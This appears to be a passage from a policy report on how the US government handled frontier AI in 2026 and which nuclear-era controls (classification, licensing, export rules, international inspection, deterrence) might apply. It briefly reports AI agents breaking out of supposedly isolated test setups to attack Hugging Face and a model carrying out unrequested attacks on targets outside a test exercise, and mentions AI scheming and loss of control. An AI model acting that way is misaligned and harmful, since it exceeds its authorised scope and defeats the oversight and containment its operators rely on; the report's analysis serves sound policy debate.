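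OpenAI complied. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Reports differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company had started with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent the government a list of names. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved them. According to Quartz (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. He had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees, so his account is probably the best guide.

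OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company accepted the delay as the quickest way to a general release while the administration worked on the framework Trump had ordered.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited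 the clause on mandatory licensing in the 2 June order and said that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

This seems legally correct for GPT-5.6, since no published order or letter required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI got the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and it held back a finished product that it wanted to sell. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

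### The unpublished framework

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but it did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described lawmakers attacking an "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

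The order had required secrecy only for the cyber test. A plausible reason is that a developer or a foreign government that knew the questions could train a model to hide what it can do. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because a company could know how to apply, how long officials have to answer and how to challenge a decision without learning anything about the test.

By September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published. The companies that had seen them in a preview were large, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. This resembles Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 complaint about the Biden administration, though here the advantage comes from knowing the rules rather than from a plan to limit the number of firms.

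Open-weight developers have a particular reason to want the text. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can switch a model off, as Anthropic did, or add a classifier after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do neither, so it needs to know before release whether the government is likely to object.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The phrase "de facto licensing system" has caught on. In a licensing system, a company needs permission to sell something and faces a penalty if it sells without it. The order of 2 June created no such requirement. Critics argue that the government got much the same result because it could ask a company to wait, and everyone knew what Lutnick could do if the company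 refused.

The events of June support the critics fairly well. Officials examined GPT-5.6 before its general release and had a say in its first customers, and Anthropic got its models back after making promises about future ones. The framework may contain deadlines and protections that make it milder than what happened in June, or it may simply make those events standard procedure. The administration could settle much of the argument by publishing the framework, but it had not done so by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists uncertainties that a published text would presumably remove, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

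### From September to December

The White House then turned towards self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

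Trump also signed two executive orders that day, neither of which added any control over models. One directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other concerned a website for government services (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group's brief is much broader than the turn towards secrecy that an intelligence chief's appointment might suggest. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies and operators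 of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

At its first meeting, in late October, the Force was to discuss how existing law applies to AI. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency. Baker Botts notes that he had also opened an investigation into several AI companies, and that the Force's tasks include considering whether liability law can hold such companies to account. Under liability law, a court can make a company pay after harm has occurred, whereas a licence requirement can stop a sale beforehand.

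The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, including misuse by foreign states, and to advise on legislation that supports innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

On 3 December administration officials met the accord's signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, to agree on dates. The companies are to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the participants discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant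 to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and state secrets. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography is probably the area of mathematics that a government would most want to keep secret. The White House publicly offered reassurance, but that doesn't tell us whether some details remain private.

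### Which nuclear controls the government used

The government kept the rules secret but left the AI models on sale. The cyber test is classified, and the framework built around it was still unpublished months after it was completed. Nuclear law did almost the reverse. Anyone could read the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data or the 1978 export criteria, but much of the technology was secret. Ordinary classification covers the cyber test because the test is the government's own information, so the government did not need anything like the "born secret" doctrine to classify it.

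It also used licensing, but in an unusual way. A reactor exporter applied under published criteria for permission to make a particular sale, whereas Anthropic faced a new worldwide licence requirement overnight and negotiated its removal over two weeks. The letters of 26 and 30 June withdrew the requirement, first in part and then entirely, rather than granting a licence.

Annex A was a list of approved recipients, a familiar idea in nuclear control. But the recipients were American institutions, so an export control ended up restricting who could use a product inside the United States. The exemption applied to whole organisations, including their foreign staff, whereas access to nuclear Restricted Data required a background investigation and a decision about each person.

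None of the orders, letters or announcements described here classified a model, its weights or a field of AI research, took models into government ownership, or stopped researchers from publishing. But the Commerce Department can send is-informed letters in confidence. The public learned of this one the same day because Anthropic announced it, and another company could have received one without disclosing it.

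## The case for classifying frontier AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He argued that American companies were close to building the most powerful weapon in history and were guarding it about as well as a start-up guards its software. People in Silicon Valley were already discussing a Manhattan Project for AI, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), and his essays brought the idea to a wider public.

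The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems could do harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.
2. To get such a system, a rival needs only its weights or the methods for training it, and both are easy to copy.
3. Companies can't keep either from a determined foreign intelligence service.
4. Nobody can take back weights or methods once they are out.
5. So the government has to restrict them beforehand.

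### How dangerous the models are

Aschenbrenner writes mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expects by 2030. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that it will produce new kinds of weapons and probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months might then decide a war. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objects that this timeline rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

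Aschenbrenner did not claim that the models of 2024 were this dangerous, and thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights alone. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States could restrict AI, Mark and Scher (2025) worried that terrorists could use advanced models and that models could escape human control. They conceded in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI.

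The evidence on hacking is now much stronger. In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest on the company's own scale.

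Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute reported its tests, all run in simulation, of a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

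None of these cases involves harm close to that of a nuclear weapon, so the comparison with weapons of mass destruction is still a forecast. Advocates reply that waiting for proof would be a mistake. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision in 1956, but they doubt that anyone would get a second chance with an AI system more intelligent than people.

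The July attack began inside OpenAI's own tests, so keeping methods secret from China would not have stopped it, but sealing the computers off from the internet might have. Aschenbrenner also wants the computers sealed off, because he regards security as the first defence against a model that its developers can't control.

### Copying and theft

Someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the fissile material. "Lock Down the Labs," in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, compares the theft of weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could use copies of it to improve its own models, which would erase any American lead.

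He thought training methods needed protection sooner, because the companies were already inventing the ones that later systems would depend on. He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, which compounds to about tenfold over two years and a hundredfold over four. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. If so, a year's worth of stolen methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

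The claim that AI companies can't prevent theft rests partly on their record. Aschenbrenner describes how an engineer charged with stealing AI code from Google pasted it into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any AI laboratory, rated its own security in 2024 at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 4 would give a laboratory some chance against the most capable states.

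Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use a similar scale, from 1 to 5. As AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains, level 5 is meant to withstand spy agencies that assign a thousand or more people to the task and may recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, and infer information from a building's power use. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, AI companies are far from that standard, and reaching it would slow their research a lot. Some people in the industry are trying anyway. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a leader of a task force of around 40 people says they want American laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years.

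Aschenbrenner doubts that private effort would be enough to protect model weights. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a crash programme by a company, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the probability down to single digits would more or less take a government project. Much of the argument depends on that one estimate. The government can do things a company can't, such as threatening leakers with prison, but Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

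Aschenbrenner's argument about competition seems stronger. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to skimp on security. If the government imposed the same rules on all of them, complying wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage. The country would keep 90 per cent of its pace, which he thinks is plainly better than losing the whole lead to theft. This supports strict security rules for every company, but it doesn't by itself show that the information has to be classified.

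Another argument for classification is that published information can't be recalled. Mark and Scher contrast troop movements, which soon go out of date, with published research, which anyone can read forever. Similarly, a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. Aschenbrenner opposes open release of the best models for this reason, but he expects companies to keep releasing models that are a couple of years behind, and he approves of this. So for weights, at least, he favors a delay rather than permanent secrecy.

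Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that it would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it wouldn't work. With no American result to check against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. The case is a good example of how withholding one measurement can matter, but a weaker example of classification, since no law required Fermi to keep quiet.

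### What the government would do

Aschenbrenner predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He doesn't think this requires nationalisation. The companies might work for the Defense Department, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. Civilian products would follow once the most dangerous period had passed, as nuclear power followed the bomb. He wants secrecy closer to that of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, with private companies still involved, as under the 1954 Act.

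He says his main claim, that the government will take over whether or not anyone likes it, is descriptive. But the essay also recommends the project, calling it the only sane option.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) its first recommendation. The commission defines AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The recommendation doesn't mention secrecy, though people often cite it as support for nuclear-style secrecy. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) specifically asks Congress for multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating for the goods they need, which would put their orders ahead of other customers'.

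Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnership with private companies and gave no specific investment plan. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He mentioned the Apollo programme in the same answer. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) share the commission's goal of American leadership but think Apollo is the better model because it drew on the whole of society. The commission seems to have used the Manhattan Project's name to suggest speed and heavy funding.

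Mark and Scher come closest to proposing a classification law. They would have Congress authorize certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including research done in companies and universities. Researchers who published their findings before the government declassified them would face penalties, much as with other classified information. Mark and Scher take the Atomic Energy Act as their precedent and sometimes describe AI research as "born secret", though a scheme in which agencies choose what to restrict sounds more like ordinary classification.

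Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the agency from the usual rulemaking procedure. White House reviews and public comment can together take eight months, by which time a rule about training methods may be out of date. They expect the scheme's biggest obstacle to be that courts presume bans on publication are unconstitutional. They call research classification a sound policy but do not endorse it as a priority.

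### Weights, methods and test results

The proposals differ in what they would restrict. Aschenbrenner wants to restrict both weights and training methods, and puts methods first because companies were already leaking them. Mark and Scher would classify research methods but handle weights through a separate government approval system, which would require a developer to show that a model was safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling API access. The commission named neither weights nor methods.

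Weights and methods leak in different ways. A company can lock up a file of weights and monitor where it goes, but a method can be an idea that one researcher explains to another in a few minutes. Protecting it means restricting what people say and where they work next. Aschenbrenner thinks this is feasible because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour of conversation.

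The results of safety and capability tests are a third candidate for classification. A detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help an attacker do the same. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission asks for test results to be secret. Mark and Scher want clear standards for approving models, which would be hard to reconcile with keeping the tests hidden. Yet the government has gone furthest toward classification in testing, since Trump's June 2026 order called for a classified test of hacking ability.

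### What would change in a laboratory

If Congress classified training methods, researchers at AI companies would need a security clearance to work on them. According to AI Frontiers, the standard background check can take months or years, as investigators review criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives. Some applicants also take a lie-detector test.

The researcher would then work in a sealed, guarded room of the kind the government uses for secret material, with no phone or fitness tracker. Colleagues on other teams would not know the details of the work. Under Aschenbrenner's list of measures, more than one person would have to approve running any code, the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing security by trying to break in, and the company would monitor its staff constantly. Researchers would also be less free to leave.

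Classification would require researchers to get permission before publishing. Aschenbrenner says the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances by 2024, so their staff might notice little difference. The change would be much greater for university researchers, who make their careers by publishing.

Classification would change hiring most. The US government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens, and by one measure, based on where people took their first degrees, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. A company could not always hire the best applicant for classified work. Researchers with other offers might also turn the work down. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave to work at a start-up.

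Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, thinks such descriptions are exaggerated. He says most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups. That is a fair answer if the aim is to protect weights, but it works less well for methods, because the people who develop them would already know the secret.

Aschenbrenner wants the computers that run the best models to be as secure as those that train them, with no connection to outside networks. A company could not sell customers API access from such a site. Nevo gives some support for this isolation, saying there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights.

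### Where the advocates stand in 2026

The commission's position is unclear. In November 2025 it proposed letting China rent, but not buy, advanced American chips above a set threshold. The proposal excluded chips whose export is already prohibited. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) shows that the recommendation on "advanced technology competition" with China is in a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether it renews the call for an AGI programme. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper, still describes a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. But it is about China's open models, which help Chinese factories adopt AI cheaply, and American secrecy would not stop that.

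Ratcliffe and Michael, the officials who have made the nuclear comparison or threatened controls in 2026, haven't publicly asked for classification. Aschenbrenner's forecast has been more accurate about the danger than about the response. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI "autonomously hacking critical systems", to change opinion in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and the Hugging Face attack was at least a mild version of one. He also expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort, but by December 2026 they had instead agreed to appoint outside auditors.

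## The case for adopting only parts of the nuclear system

Many people who take the nuclear comparison seriously do not want the secret national project that Aschenbrenner forecast. They would leave AI research in private hands and mostly open, and adopt only the parts of the nuclear system they think would work.

### A single federal regulator

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic credit the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies into the nuclear business, with generations of American leadership in civilian and military nuclear technology. Both are at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. They argue that a country with a great-power rival needs one clear set of federal rules that encourages commercial development. Aschenbrenner responds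 to the same rivalry by calling for secrecy.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974 partly because they conflicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sam Altman has suggested as a model for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), took over only the regulatory job. An AI regulator that also had to promote the industry could face the same conflict.

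Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes step by step how licensing might work. A company would first tell the government about any planned training run above a set amount of compute. Later, like the builders of nuclear power plants, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator could refuse permission for a run. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could demand more safeguards before release. A company that refused to take part could not buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

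An auditor could check for undeclared training by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the company can keep its methods secret.

A regulator of this kind could stop a badly secured training run or delay a dangerous release. Researchers could still publish, and developers of smaller models would need no permission to train them. If Congress copied the 1954 Act closely, companies under foreign control could not get a licence.

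Deciding who needs the licence is harder. A frontier model is not as easy to recognise as a reactor, so lawmakers have usually relied on training compute, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps). By Belfield's figures, that is about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such a threshold is a poor trigger for regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it "thinks" about a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

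The operations are also hard to count. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and developers use one model to produce training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work and the operations used to produce that data should count. Different states could give different answers, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, perhaps once its yearly spending on AI research passes a certain amount. They take no position on how strict the rules should then be, so their trigger could be used for a full licensing scheme or a simple duty to report.

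Critics of licensing worry that it would cause delays. Belfield answers that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, that each manages one or two a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of the total. The cost may well be small, but the pace has quickened since he wrote. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was ready to release GPT-6 Astra by September. A regulator that took six months over each application would hold up the industry even if compliance cost little.

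### Tests by cleared government scientists

Staff at AI companies mostly aren't allowed to know which answers would help someone build a nuclear bomb, which makes it hard for the companies to stop their models from giving those answers. Anthropic gave this as its reason for involving the government, saying in a press release quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the sensitivity of the information made the risks hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone".

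Anthropic's partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons. The agency spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. It used the results to draw up a list of signs that a conversation is becoming dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Such a list can be useful to people who have never seen a weapon design.

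Anthropic and the government's laboratories then built a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and worrying. To protect customers' privacy, they tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA experts checked its judgements, which were right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary testing. By August 2025 Anthropic was using the classifier on some real conversations.

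The classifier's 96 per cent accuracy on about 300 prompts means roughly a dozen mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether those were false alarms or missed threats. Suppose that people hold a million conversations about nuclear topics and ten of them are attempts to build a weapon. If the classifier wrongly flags even 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms along with, at best, ten real ones. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations, or the company has to block many harmless users, such as physics students. Anthropic reported in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that early results on real conversations suggested the classifier worked well. It also offers the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

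The arrangement was voluntary, but two members of Congress want to put something like it into law. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July. The bill would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test advanced models for deceptive or unpredictable behaviour and for their ability to produce sensitive nuclear information. The laboratories would also develop technical standards and plans for containing a dangerous system.

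Developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the bill promises to protect their trade secrets. Its definition of an "AI nuclear incident", which Deseret News summarises, is quite broad:

- a model producing Restricted Data, or instructions likely to help someone unlawfully build, obtain or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- loss of control over nuclear weapons, material or facilities
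- a terrorist group or foreign adversary gaining access to such a system or interfering with it
- "scheming" by an AI, roughly the hidden pursuit of its own aims, in connection with weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that developers could instead be covered by meeting a compute test. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, say whether further laws were needed, and update the report annually until the programme ended after seven years.

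Maloy wants testing to happen before models reach the public, but her aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News that the bill is "not putting guardrails" on AI. It would gather evidence, and Congress could debate restrictions later. Companies could still publish research and sell their models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would also have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI, but its scope includes civil liberties and the labour market.

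An obvious gap is that nobody tests small developers' models. Caprio answered that companies such as DeepSeek, in China, train their models on the answers of larger ones, so testing the large models in effect tests the small ones. This is only partly convincing, because DeepSeek also trains large models of its own, and a developer that trains on Claude's answers doesn't get Claude's classifier. Zhang and Henderson would rather give smaller developers a clear way to request a government evaluation, with particular attention to open-weight models and to AI systems that can do scientific research on their own.

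Supporters of partial adoption also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and argued that this showed the need for tighter control of plutonium. If a chatbot can produce a similar design, a filter that blocks it addresses only the design work, which is easier than obtaining plutonium. Still, the filter is cheap to run and interferes with very few other uses.

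The ATOMIC Act has made little progress since it went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists one co-sponsor and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Export licences for model weights

The United States has come closest to a standing export licence for AI models with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide,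 revised the scheme for approving foreign data centres, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The weights control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights had been published. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains a further exemption that let the threshold rise over time. If a developer published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, any closed model trained with less compute would drop out of the control. The government would then protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones.

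The rule sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan | Few restrictions | Companies based there could move weights within the group, under security conditions |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland | National quotas, with larger amounts for approved data centres | Licence required, and officials would normally refuse |
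| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Officials would normally refuse | Officials would normally refuse |

Under these terms, an American company could not have put a copy of its best model on a Chinese customer's servers, or given one to an Indian partner, without a licence it was unlikely to get. It could still have sold API access to foreigners, because the weights would not have moved. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips.

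Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration told officials not to enforce it in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier.

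Defenders could point out that countries in the second tier faced a quota rather than a ban, and that a company could get more chips by having its data centre approved. That answers the complaint about chips better than the one about status. The Polish government had to explain to voters why Washington trusted Ireland more than Poland, a NATO member. The complaint also has little to do with model weights, which almost no company was trying to export. The administration could have dropped the quotas and kept the control on weights, but it set out to scrap both.

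The letter Anthropic received in June 2026 was in some ways harsher than the 2025 rule, because it came without warning and also covered API access. Under the 2025 rule, a company could have worked out months ahead whether its model needed a licence.

### International inspection

An American licence does not restrict models trained elsewhere, so people have looked to the international side of the nuclear system. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which opposes such an agency, lists Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the idea's supporters.

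Belfield has proposed a detailed version with four institutions. The first is the licensing scheme described earlier, and the second is an International AI Agency. The agency would set common standards for frontier training, check that companies and countries met them, and share the benefits of AI with member countries. It could begin by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised, then try monitoring chips remotely, and only later send inspectors into data centres.

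The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's version would offer access to the most advanced chips, which a country could import only if the agency had certified its domestic rules. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that it was still where its owner said it was.

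The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks it would be more legitimate and less threatening to others than a purely American project or one run by a technology company. It is also the part of his plan most like the Manhattan Project, though he proposes it as an alternative to a national project.

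Together these institutions would prevent secret frontier training in any country that depends on imported chips. They would leave smaller models and ordinary uses of AI alone.

Belfield answers three objections. Some critics say governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they did agree about nuclear weapons in 1957, when the IAEA began work. He replies that testing will produce the evidence. Others say software can't be inspected like uranium, and he replies that training needs enormous, visible data centres, even if the finished model is only a file. Others call the IAEA a failure, but he says most assessments find it remarkably successful. Its record on preventing proliferation is mixed, since India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea withdrew from it.

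Belfield's reply about data centres matters most, but he acknowledges that the case for his institutions becomes much weaker if better methods let developers train frontier models with much less compute or spread the work over many small sites. His plan also started from the rules in Biden's executive order, which required companies to notify the government of large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

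Another difficulty is how long such institutions take to build. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in KHK RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. Belfield accepts that his institutions might take years or decades, but takes comfort from the IAEA's modest start, when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

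### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows more from nuclear strategy than from nuclear law. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack without expecting its own destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a similar standoff already exists in AI, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

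*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and would go as far as bombing the data centre. Because each side knows this, neither should try to gain sole control. On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AI would be self-defeating, because China would see it coming and try to wreck it.

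The three also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and for this they do borrow nuclear controls. Governments would track advanced chips somewhat as they track uranium, and developers would guard the weights of the most capable models like weapons secrets. Ordinary commercial AI would continue, and they want the United States to compete hard in it.

Deterrence of this kind needs both sides to recognise the forbidden act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence might look like a company training its next product. A government could strike too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait until a superintelligence was finished. To make the standoff safer, the paper proposes that governments tell each other which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond, prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and build large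 data centres away from cities. This might reduce the damage from a mistake, but states would still have to agree on which projects are forbidden, and an IAEA for AI would need roughly the same agreement.

### Taking the parts without the whole

Supporters of a partial approach can point out that Congress itself gave up government ownership of reactors, and then of fuel, while keeping licensing and secrecy. If Congress could change those controls separately for nuclear technology, there is no obvious reason why governments must adopt all or none of them for AI.

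The controls also act on different things. A laboratory can test a model for nuclear knowledge without any restrictions on chips, and requiring an export licence for model weights doesn't stop a university from publishing a training method. An essay from CIRSD, an international affairs research centre, defends nuclear governance against recent critics but accepts that the parallel with AI has limits. Its main lesson is that Washington should lead on AI governance without trying to monopolise it.

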